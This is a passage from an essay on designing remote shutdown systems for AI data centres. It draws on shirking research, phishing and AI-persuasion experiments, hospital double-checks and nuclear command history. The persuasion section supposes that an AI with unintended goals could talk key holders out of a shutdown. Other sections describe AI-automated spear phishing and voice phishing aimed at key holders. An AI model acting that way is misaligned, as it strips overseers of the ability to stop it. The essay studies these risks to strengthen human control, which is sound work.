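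In Sagan's example, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn also starts at 75% but reduces the chance proportionally with each added guard, which seems more plausible because the chance never reaches zero. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points (Sagan) | Each added guard reduces effectiveness by 15% (Bunn) | Each added guard reduces effectiveness by 5% (Bunn) |
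|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard slightly weakens security, and six guards are useless. But if each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, six guards are almost perfect. Bunn points out that no published data show which assumption is right.

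The evidence that shirking exists is stronger than the evidence that it outweighs the benefit of extra people. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people checked an automated system less when they worked in pairs. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a short economic model in which adding a team member always reduces everyone's effort. Whether the team in the model becomes less reliable depends on how much trouble each member saves by working slightly less hard.

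Adding holders can also make people braver. Bunn cites guards at some American nuclear plants who said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to have a chance of winning. Likewise, a holder may find it easier to order a very expensive shutdown if two others also sign the order.

#### Taking more risk

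Sagan's third reason is that people who feel protected may take more risks. He cites research that found that safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles out.

His main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, and the second was supposed to hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, worried about how the cold would affect the first seal. Four senior managers there initially supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold then made both seals less resilient, and both failed.

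The official inquiry instead emphasised pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules had made risky flights seem normal. Sagan argues that neither account explains why the managers didn't ask for more time. The testimony about the backup seal supports him, but evidence from one decision can't show how often backups make people reckless. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, this effect did not reduce security by itself, though it left the system more exposed to infiltrators.

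An AI company could make the same mistake by running a more dangerous model because nine people have the power to stop it. But Sagan's overall case rests mostly on analogies and illustrative numbers. Bunn suggested collecting data from mock break-ins at nuclear plants, although guards who know they are being tested have little reason to shirk. Thirteen years later, Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both men realise they lacked good empirical work on insider threats (panel transcript from Stanford's security centre, CISAC, 2017).

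### Keys as bargaining power

A holder can benefit from a key without using it. If developers, board members and several political leaders could each stop an AI company's services remotely, any of them could threaten to do so until the company met a safety condition. With more holders, someone with a well-founded concern would be more likely to hold a key, and the company would have a reason to fix problems before anyone made a threat. Rival governments could even hold switches to each other's AI laboratories as a deterrent. The binomial calculation omits these benefits because they don't require a shutdown.

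*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a research agenda on preventing human extinction from AI. It considers two institutes that worry about each other's risk-taking and might each give the other some control over how they use a new technology. Critch and Krueger also suggest that some systems might shut down only if every overseer agrees, while others might shut down if any one overseer orders it.

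But they warn that if society had come to depend on the system, a malicious actor who gained access could easily abuse the power to threaten a shutdown. They would therefore limit access to highly secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable. They also worry that frequent shutdowns, perhaps caused by disagreements between the parties over whether the system is working properly, could make it too unreliable to be worth sharing.

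This counts heavily against wide access, though it does not refute the bargaining argument, since a trustworthy holder might use the threat well. A holder could use the threat as effectively to get a pay rise or a political favour as to get a safety test. If each of 20 holders had a 1% chance per year of making an improper threat, the company would face at least one in about 18% of years. Holders who sincerely disagree about safety could also make incompatible demands, and the company would have to satisfy the most alarmed of them.

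Revocable access helps only if the right person can revoke it. If the company can cancel a key as soon as its holder makes a threat, the holder has no bargaining power. If the company needs a regulator's approval, a conscientious holder keeps some leverage, but an extortionist may keep it too until the regulator acts. A few institutions that are independent of the company and of each other could provide much of the intended pressure on the company, with far fewer people able to abuse it.

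Critch and Krueger also see their warning as a reason not to build AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. When people depend on such systems, a threat to shut them down is more frightening, but carrying it out does more harm, so a responsible holder might be unable to make the threat credibly while a reckless one still could.

### What a higher threshold can fix

Moving from 1 of 5 to 3 of 5 prevents any single holder from stopping the data centre, whether by mistake or out of malice or greed. It also takes away the leverage of a lone holder who is right to want a stop, unless that person can persuade two others. At 5 of 5, each holder has leverage again, because any one of them can block a stop by refusing to sign.

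The protection against honest mistakes requires holders to judge separately. In the model, if all five holders rely on the same misleading alert and make the same error, the harmful stop goes ahead 16% of the time at every threshold from 1 of 5 to 5 of 5.

Shirking is harder to fix by raising the threshold. A higher threshold may make holders more likely to answer the phone, because the group is less able to manage without them, but it may also make them less careful about what they sign. If an order needs three signatures, each signer may assume that the other two have checked it. On Sagan's numbers, a forged order would get past one signer 25% of the time, past two 16% and past three 17%, so the third signature would add nothing. With Bunn's 5% reduction, it would get past three signers about 3% of the time.

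A company may take bigger risks because it has a shutdown switch, and requiring several keyholders to agree doesn't prevent that. More impressive safeguards might even encourage this.

With a dead man's switch, raising the threshold for renewals gives each holder more power to stop the system. If all five holders must approve a renewal, one mistaken or malicious refusal causes a wrongful shutdown.

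## Experiments on deceiving key holders and on second checkers

The earlier calculations used an invented 2% chance per year that an attacker captures any given key. Researchers have measured something related, the share of employees who fall for a deceptive message, as well as how often a second person catches a colleague's mistake. The experiments involved hospital staff, office workers and online volunteers, so an operator would need to adjust the results before applying them to shutdown keys.

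### How often employees fall for phishing

Phishing is social engineering by message, usually an email that tries to get the reader to open a link or enter a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed such a programme at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight monthly rounds in 2023, the centre sent ten different fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees. It randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

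The choice of email mattered far more than the training. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which suggests that few employees paid much attention to the lesson. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The centre's annual security course made no detectable difference, however recently employees had taken it.

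In an earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that this kind of training did not make employees more resilient and may even have made them easier to fool. An operator should therefore not count on a standard course to make a careless holder safe.

Clicking on a link is also very different from misusing a key. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020. The employees clicked 12.5% of the time, but when an email led to a page that asked for their credentials, only 3% entered them. Signing a false stop order is probably more like entering credentials, since the holder has to take a deliberate second step.

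Employees who had clicked on one email were also more likely to click on the next one (20%, compared with 9% for those who had not). An operator could use such tests to choose holders, though a clean record is only weak evidence that someone won't click later. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month.

#### Messages written by AI

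The emails in these trials were written for thousands of people at once, while an attacker who wants a shutdown key would write to a few holders individually. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* tested messages that AI had tailored to each recipient.

In this 2024 trial, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in a fully automated email. The click rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails sent to a control group. About 40% of the people who received AI-written emails said the personal details had made them more trusting.

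Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked two groups with similar knowledge of phishing to rate emails. Participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. The more personal the message and the more credible its sender, the less suspicious it seemed. But participants risked nothing by misjudging an email, and their ratings don't show how many would have clicked.

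Automation also reduces the extra work of attacking a larger group. When an expert had to research each target, attacking 20 holders took four times as much work as attacking five. If AI does the research and the writing, the extra 15 holders add very little work for the attacker.

### From one deceived holder to a forged order

Assume that one attempt has a 5% chance of fooling one holder, a figure between the 3% who entered credentials and the 12.5% who clicked. If an attacker tries each holder once, the chance of fooling at least one is 23% with five holders and 64% with 20. If an order requires three holders, the chance of fooling enough of them is 0.12% with five holders and 7.5% with 20, by the binomial formula. Quadrupling the group without raising the threshold therefore makes a forged order about 65 times as likely.

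The table repeats the calculation with rates from the trials and adds a 5-of-9 rule, which raises both the threshold and the number of holders.

| Chance that one attempt fools a holder | 3 of 5 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (least effective email at UC San Diego Health) | 0.006% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| 5% (illustrative) | 0.12% | 7.5% | 0.003% |
| 12.5% (average click rate, 2016–2020) | 1.6% | 46% | 0.25% |
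| 30.8% (most effective email at UC San Diego Health) | 17% | 97% | 11% |
| 54% (clicks on tailored AI-written emails) | 57% | over 99.9% | 60% |

Against a weak attack, requiring 5 of 9 key holders instead of 3 of 5 cuts the risk by a factor of 35 or more. Against the most effective hospital email, it cuts the risk by only about a third. If an attempt fools more than half of holders on average, the larger group is slightly easier to capture, because a fooled majority becomes more likely as the group grows. A threshold is therefore most useful when each holder is already fairly hard to fool.

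A 3-of-20 rule is at least hard to block, since an attacker would have to talk 18 holders out of signing.

The choice of holders also matters. An attacker would have a 5.8% chance of fooling three of five holders at once if each had the 20% click rate of recent clickers, and about a 0.7% chance if each had the 9% rate of those who had not clicked.

#### One story for everybody

All these figures assume that holders are fooled independently of one another. That assumption fails if an attacker sends every holder the same persuasive story, because a story that fools one holder is more likely to fool the others.

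The hospital's ten emails had an average success rate of 12.6%. If each holder's risk were independent, an attacker would have a 1.7% chance of fooling three of five holders. If the attacker instead picks one of the ten emails at random and sends it to all five, the chance rises to 3.9%, because the three strongest emails account for almost all of the successes. An attacker who already knows which email works best has a 17% chance.

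In the extreme case, a story fools either every key holder or none, like the common cause in the earlier calculations. If the story works 5% of the time, the attack succeeds 5% of the time, whatever the threshold. For 3 of 5, that is 43 times the rate when key holders are fooled independently. For 3 of 20, it is lower than the independent rate of 7.5%, because that rule is weak enough for separate mistakes to defeat it.

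Holders can also warn each other. Lain and colleagues found that employees who reported suspicious emails could together detect a new phishing campaign quickly, without overwhelming the company with reports. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, employees reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, the chance that at least one holder raises the alarm is 25% with five holders and 69% with 20. The alarm helps only if it arrives before the third signature, which is another reason for a short delay before a stop order takes effect. Holders would also need a way to authenticate warnings, because the attacker's message in the data centre example was a false warning.

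If stolen credentials keep working, an attacker can collect them over time, as with leaked keys. The share of hospital employees who clicked a phishing link at least once in eight months, 56%, is then more relevant than the monthly average. Earlier successes help much less if the attacker needs three signatures on one order that expires within the hour.

### Conversations with a persuasive AI

After a first email, an attacker can answer a key holder's objections or have an AI system do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

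In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader without knowing whether it was a human or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

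Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. As an illustration, if key holders changed their minds about a stop order at the same rates, an attacker using AI would win over at least three of five holders 46% of the time, and a human attacker 9% to 22% of the time. Holders should be harder to persuade, since agreeing with a policy in a survey has no consequences. But the example shows that requiring several holders to agree magnifies differences in persuasive skill, because an AI that is up to twice as likely as a human to convert one holder is up to five times as likely to convert at least three of five.

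The fourth experiment involved real money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by 21 pence. The stakes were much smaller than those of shutting down a data centre.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Persuasiveness was also more closely related to the number of factual claims in a conversation than to the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

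For a shutdown system, this favours short requests in a fixed format, with no free-form conversation between the requester and the holders. This would remove the advantage of volume, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. A short delay would help by giving holders time to check the facts with somebody else, but not by letting the persuasion wear off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but nothing suggests that it fades within minutes.

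The persuader could also be the system the holders are trying to stop. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with goals its developers did not intend could influence the people who oversee it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, such an AI could block a shutdown by persuading just three holders to wait. Holders can reduce this risk by deciding without consulting the system, but they may depend on it for information about what is happening.

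### How often a second person catches the error

A deceived holder does no harm under a 3-of-5 rule if the other signers notice the deception. Hospitals have studied a similar safeguard for decades, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. In an independent double-check, each nurse does the whole check separately, without knowing what the other found.

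*Independent Double Checks*, an article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, lists studies in which a second checker caught from 15% to 100% of errors. Two studies of pharmacy work reported 95%. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that in a simulated emergency, double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong dose from 9% to only 33%.

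According to ISMP, a second person is good at catching random slips, such as arithmetic mistakes, because two people rarely make the same one, but an error that comes from outside, such as a badly designed label, is likely to mislead both. A forged stop order also comes from outside and is designed to mislead, so the 95% figures are probably far too optimistic for it.

#### Two nurses are better than one, but not by much

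Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a randomised simulation in which her team planted errors in drug orders and had 82 nurses work both alone and in independent pairs. Nurses caught 66% of the errors alone and 78% in pairs. A pair would have caught 89% if each member had checked as well as a nurse alone and had missed errors independently of the other. Adding a second nurse therefore reduced missed errors by about a third, when it could have reduced them by two-thirds.

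Westbrook blames social loafing, which Sagan calls shirking. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure appears to describe each nurse individually, since pairs caught more errors than nurses working alone.

Nurses with at least five years in the job caught about 82% of the errors when working in pairs, compared with 63% when working alone. Less experienced nurses gained nothing from working in pairs.

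If the simulation's results applied to forged orders, one signer would let a forged order through 34% of the time. Two signers would let it through 11% of the time if they checked independently, but 22% of the time if they performed like the real pairs. Experienced holders might do better. The simulation did not test a third checker.

#### When the second person merely agrees

Double-checking worked much less well on real hospital wards than in the simulation. Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required an independent check for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of the checks were independent. In 93% of them, the nurses shared information during the check, so the second nurse tended to see what the first had led her to expect. Doses that went through the required double-check had no fewer errors than the others.

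Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors did not increase, though other improvements in the unit could have hidden a small increase. She wants hospitals to let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile, while ISMP wants to reserve the checks for the riskiest tasks and have them done properly. Neither defends routine checks that nurses do together.

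The wider literature doesn't settle whether a second checker reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, but only one of the three good-quality ones found a significant benefit, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. They also found that nurses often skip checks because of interruptions, time pressure or the lack of a free colleague, all of which are likely in a shutdown emergency.

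Second checks seem to be weakest in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be caught when the nurses began their double-check, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. Staff in another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, typically carried out only one of the seven items on a double-check.

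More open-ended reviews can work. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in which emergency physicians regularly reviewed each other's cases. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, the reviews significantly reduced adverse events, mostly by preventing near misses. A second doctor may notice more by rethinking the case than a second nurse does by confirming a number.

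The hospital evidence favours building independence into a shutdown system's equipment, because a written policy is unlikely to enforce it. The signing device could hide whether anyone else has signed until the holder has decided. It could also prompt the holder to make specific checks. In one study listed by ISMP, nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identity. The equivalent for a key holder would be a prompt to confirm the order with the control room, on a number the holder already has.

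Hiding signatures would not help if every holder relied on the same machine. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly, which is called automation bias. If three holders approve a stop because an AI monitor recommended it, their signatures may reflect only the monitor's judgement. At least one signer should have another source of evidence, such as a direct report from an engineer.

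### From ordinary staff to trained custodians

None of these experiments tested people who hold shutdown keys. The participants either did routine work, such as reading email or giving medication, or took part in a study with little at stake.

Trained custodians could well be harder to fool than hospital employees. An employee expects an occasional email about vacation policy and has little reason to examine it closely. A request to shut down a data centre is so unusual that a key holder should be suspicious at once, and the holder may also have a written procedure to follow. The phishing test also removed one protection, because UC San Diego Health set its email filters to let the simulated messages through.

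But rarity also means that holders get little practice, and a real emergency gives them a good reason to hurry. An attacker can spend months preparing to deceive five people. It is also uncertain how holders would respond to voice calls. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) had participants play company staff and answer three phone calls each, without telling them that the callers were AI bots. That setup can measure whether people give information to a plausible stranger, but not how a holder would respond to an urgent call in a colleague's cloned voice with a real data centre at stake.

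The trials also count only one kind of mistake, acting on a false message. A holder who distrusts every message would pass every phishing test but would also refuse to sign a genuine stop order. An operator who tests holders should therefore mix genuine practice orders with false ones and record both kinds of error.

Testing a small group of holders provides little data. If an operator tests five holders every month for a year and none of them falls for a false order, the 60 results show with 95% confidence only that the rate of deception is below about 5%. At a 5% rate, an attacker who tried once to deceive each holder under a 3-of-20 rule would still have a 7.5% chance of success. Monthly tests would also make stop orders routine, so the holders' behaviour in tests may not predict well how they would respond to the first real order in years.

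## How nuclear command divides its keys

Nuclear weapons officers are probably the closest real example of people trained to guard keys they may never use. They pass reliability checks, work under detailed written rules and rehearse for an order that nobody has given since 1945. Enough of their history is now public to compare with the calculations and experiments.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the basic problem of nuclear command the always/never dilemma. Weapons should always fire when the rightful authority orders it, and never otherwise. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares how nine nuclear-armed states handle this dilemma. A state that cares most about "always" tends to accept looser controls, because every lock or extra signature might delay a genuine order. In the early American debates, President Eisenhower and the Strategic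 Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, leaned towards "always", while the Atomic Energy Commission and later President Kennedy leaned towards "never".

A failed shutdown is like a genuine launch order that has no effect, and a wrongful shutdown is like an unauthorised launch. But nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight, while an operator can often restart a data centre after a wrongful shutdown. With a dangerous AI system, the irreversible mistake may be a failed shutdown, so an operator who copied the rules for launching missiles would be guarding against the wrong error. The command that stops a launch is a better model for a shutdown, and American missile crews can send it much more easily than they can launch.

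### One person decides, many carry it out

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. In the United States, only the president has the authority. The Congressional Research Service says the president doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

The president has no button, however. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the steps:

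1. The president chooses a strike, usually from a book of prepared plans that a military aide carries in a briefcase.
2. He proves his identity to a command centre, normally the one at the Pentagon, with a code printed on a card known as the "biscuit". The card unlocks no weapons.
3. The command centre sends the crews a coded message of about 150 characters, which includes the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles.
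4. The crews take their own code cards from locked safes and check that the message is genuine. They then unlock the weapons and launch them together, which on a submarine reportedly takes four people.

The threshold for deciding is therefore 1 of 1, but nobody can launch a missile alone. The others involved confirm that the order is genuine, but they have no vote on whether it is wise. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. The defence secretary's role is unclear. A Pentagon official testified in 2017 that the order would pass through the secretary, but former secretary William Perry said it could go directly to commanders and that the secretary could not stop it.

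The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) replies that an immediate decision is rarely necessary and that there would usually be time to involve several people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that earlier reforms aimed to prevent a launch without the president's approval, while today's proposals aim to prevent the president from ordering an unwise first strike. More locks and launch officers do little to prevent such a strike, because the order would be genuine.

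A shutdown system can have the same gap. If three of five holders must sign and all three sign whatever the chief executive orders, the threshold protects against a forged order but not a foolish one. The American debate also suggests a single threshold need not cover every case. An operator could let one person order an emergency stop but require more people to approve a stop planned for next month.

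### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Whoever has a weapon without this lock may be able to use it. The lock lets soldiers guard and move a weapon while someone far away keeps the code.

The United States adopted these locks because it had placed weapons with its allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy halted further deployments there until there were plans to install the locks. American officials wanted to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, and to prevent what one document called "a psychotic attempt to fire one". *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy's order of June 6, committed the government to buying locks for all weapons already with NATO commands or due to go there. The order covered weapons held by American forces as well as allied ones, so Kennedy did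 not rule out a psychotic attempt by his own troops.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish codes that authenticate an order from codes that enable a weapon. An authenticating code shows a crew that the order is genuine, but only the rules stop the crew from acting without one. An enabling code is physically necessary, even for a crew that ignores the rules. In the data centre example, the power controller does both jobs, because it checks the signatures and cuts the power only if they are valid. If it only displayed the signatures to a technician with a master switch, the threshold would hold only if the technician followed it.

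The locks spread slowly beyond Europe. The US Department of Defense memo *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision for the main American land-based missile until a feasibility study was ready. Knight-Boyle notes that American submarines did not have coded control devices on all their missiles until 1997. Before then, a submarine crew that had lost contact with its commanders could still have launched. This helped ensure that the missiles could always be used when needed, but made it harder to ensure that they would never be used without authorization.

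### The two-person rule

Requiring two people is the usual protection against a lone rogue or a careless mistake. Lewis and Tertrais point out that "two-man rule" covers several arrangements. Two people may have to turn keys or enter parts of a code together. An official may have to be present to verify the person giving the order. Or a state may run two chains of command, for example one for missiles and one for warheads, so that an order has to arrive through both.

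Two governments can share control in a similar way. From 1958 to 1963, British crews operated American Thor missiles in Britain under "dual-key" control, according to the retired rear admiral John Gower (2019, in *United Kingdom*). This was in effect a 2-of-2 rule, which gave each government a veto.

The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) are meant to keep the second person from becoming a spectator, as many of the second nurses in the hospital studies did. Both people must know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised step. No individual or code-handling team may have access to a combination of codes and devices that reveals everything needed to launch. Before a simulated launch, two people who did not prepare the missile site must inspect it.

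The equipment also enforces the rule. A Minuteman crew's two launch switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, so one officer can't turn both at once. The distance doesn't stop two officers who agree with each other, or one who threatens the other, so the Air Force relies on a second crew somewhere else to prevent that.

Nuclear command also limits how long a leaked code is useful. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota replace the launch codes every year, and that visiting each launch site can take up to 20 hours. An operator with five keys could replace them with far less work, so it has less excuse for leaving them unchanged.

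### How a Minuteman squadron votes

Crews launch Minuteman III missiles from underground control centres miles away from the silos. A squadron has 50 missiles and five centres, each with a crew of two officers. When both officers turn their switches, their centre casts one launch vote. Votes from two centres are enough to launch. As Knight-Boyle points out, the launch would go ahead even if the six officers in the other three centres refused to take part.

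Any centre can also send an inhibit command, which blocks a launch. The Air Force rules require that at least two centres can monitor and inhibit each missile, and a crew that sees an unauthorised launch command must begin to inhibit it immediately. However, one centre can't veto an authorised launch, because several others can override its inhibit command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

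The effect of a single vote is less clear. According to the same article, one crew cannot launch alone. But the safety rules put a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single vote, to give the other centres time to notice and inhibit it. The timer makes sense only if a lone vote would eventually take effect. A surviving crew could then carry out an order after an attack had destroyed the other four centres, and in peacetime the other centres would have at least half an hour to stop a rogue crew.

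| Launch votes | Centres inhibiting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | The launch apparently goes ahead after at least 30 minutes |
| One | One | No launch |
| Two | None | Launch |
| Several | One | Launch, because the votes override the inhibition |

Other rules fit this reading. If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew must normally remove the launch codes and keep only the code for inhibiting. If a centre could launch a missile and no other centre could block it, someone must lock the missile by hand. In peacetime, a crew therefore loses the power to launch when nobody else could stop it. In a crisis, a lone centre may receive launch codes, but it must normally have two full crews on duty, and both must authenticate the order.

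An aircraft can also launch the missiles if the ground centres are out of action. Under the rules, ground crews must not let a "hold-off timer" for the aircraft reach zero without authorisation. The timer seems to work like a dead man's switch that hands over control instead of stopping a machine. If the crews die and can no longer keep the aircraft locked out, the timer runs down and the aircraft can take over.

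#### Borrowing the timer for a shutdown

The data centre's operator could use the same idea. Two of the five holders together could stop it immediately, and one alone could stop it after 30 minutes unless another holder objected. The earlier assumptions still apply, so each holder can sign 90% of the time and an attacker has a 2% chance per year of capturing each key. A further assumption is that each of the other four holders has an 80% chance of noticing and blocking a false order in time.

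The chance of a genuine order failing for lack of signers drops from 0.046% under an ordinary 2-of-5 rule to 0.001%. The chance of an attacker causing a wrongful shutdown rises only from 0.38% to 0.40% per year, because a false order from a single captured key succeeds only if all four other holders miss it. Raising or lowering an ordinary threshold never gives as good a trade-off.

The arrangement has two drawbacks: the stop comes half an hour late when only one holder can sign, and a single captured or mistaken holder can block it. The figures also depend on the holders noticing the false order independently. An attacker who silenced the alert would defeat all four at once.

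#### Holders in pairs

Launching a Minuteman without the half-hour delay takes at least four of the squadron's ten officers, who must include two complete crews. Suppose ten data-centre holders were arranged in five pairs, two of which must act, and each holder again had a 90% chance of being available and a 2% chance per year of being captured. They would fail to deliver a genuine order 0.55% of the time, compared with 0.0009% if any four of the ten could act. An attacker's chance would be about 0.00016% per year instead of 0.003%. Pairing therefore makes capture about 19 times less likely but failure about 600 times more likely, because one absent holder also makes a partner's key useless. Missile crews can accept this because each crew's officers are already on duty in the same room. Holders who take calls at home probably shouldn't be organised in pairs.

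Neither the votes nor the inhibitions work if the network fails. In October 2010, F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 missiles at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer* reported that John Noonan, a former launch officer there, blamed "one little circuit board". The 50 connections failed from a common cause, so more officers would not have restored them.

In such cases, the rules require people to go to the missile. If nobody can monitor it and it has not already disabled itself, they must lock it in a safe position by hand. A remote shutdown system needs a similar fallback, which in a data centre might be an engineer who can reach the power supply.

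### When one attack could kill the holders

If only the president can order a launch, an enemy has one main target. According to Blair (2014), secret American studies concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. The obvious answer is to let commanders elsewhere act when they cannot reach the president, so that killing him may not prevent a launch.

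#### American delegation

In April 1956, Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Instructions he approved in 1959 also allowed certain commanders to respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no way to contact the president. American communications were slow and there was almost no early warning, so a president who kept all the authority risked being unable to use it.

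Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that, under these orders, a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse. Eisenhower's conditions reduced the danger, but each commander had to judge during a crisis whether they were met.

From 1957 to 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The targets included the Soviet Union and China, Knight-Boyle writes. In October 1968, all of President Johnson's advisers at a meeting on the subject recommended major revisions, and he agreed. Later governments reduced delegation further, and the last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials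 gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

Part of the reason was that faster communications and early warning made a president's order more likely to arrive in time, so there was less need for anyone else to act without one. A shutdown operator faces a similar choice between paying for reliable contact with a few keyholders and giving more people the power to act alone. But better communications don't help if an emergency moves faster than people can confer. A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* argues that people defending against cyberattacks may need some authority in advance for this reason. Delegating the power to turn off a machine is also much less frightening than delegating the power to use nuclear weapons.

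#### Britain's letters and the Soviet "dead hand"

In Britain only the prime minister can authorise a nuclear launch. Gower says that in a crisis the prime minister may name deputies who can take the decision if he or she dies. This protects against the loss of the prime minister without letting several people act at once, because each deputy gains the power only when the person before them dies. But it also means that someone could transfer authority to the wrong person by falsely reporting the prime minister's death.

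An attack could also kill the deputies and destroy the communications. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each submarine that carries nuclear missiles. Only the sitting prime minister knows what the letters say. A commander on patrol may open the letter only after a long series of checks indicates that a devastating attack has taken place. Even after a successful attack on the leadership, an enemy cannot rule out that the letters order retaliation.

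The letters work only because the submarine carries everything it needs to launch. Gower says that British missiles have no permissive action links. The controls depend on people instead. Two authenticated operators handle a launch order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. Two officers on the submarine, neither of them the commander, check and decode it using two separate sets of codes. The commander must also confirm that the order passes the authentication checks, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Submarines* (2020).

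The American and British arrangements guard against opposite errors. Because American missiles have coded locks, a submarine crew that loses contact cannot launch, even if the dead president would have wanted it to. A British crew in the same position can launch, so Britain has to trust it not to do so without authorization. Britain has fewer people to trust because it normally has only one missile submarine on patrol.

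Blair writes that the Soviet Union refused to delegate in advance because its political system depended on central control. It dug deep bunkers for its commanders and built an apparatus, known as the "dead hand", that automated retaliation. This reduced the need to trust subordinates but increased the need to trust sensors and machinery. An AI company that replaces its key holders with an automatic shutdown makes the same trade, although a false alarm would lose it revenue and customers rather than start a war.

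A sealed letter for a data centre might tell the engineers on site to stop everything if they cannot reach any of the five holders for six hours. An attacker who silenced all the holders to prevent a shutdown would then cause one. A long telephone outage would also cause a shutdown. Slow checks like Britain's might reduce that risk, but many emergencies in a data centre cannot wait as long as nuclear retaliation can.

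### Lapses

#### Presidents and their cards

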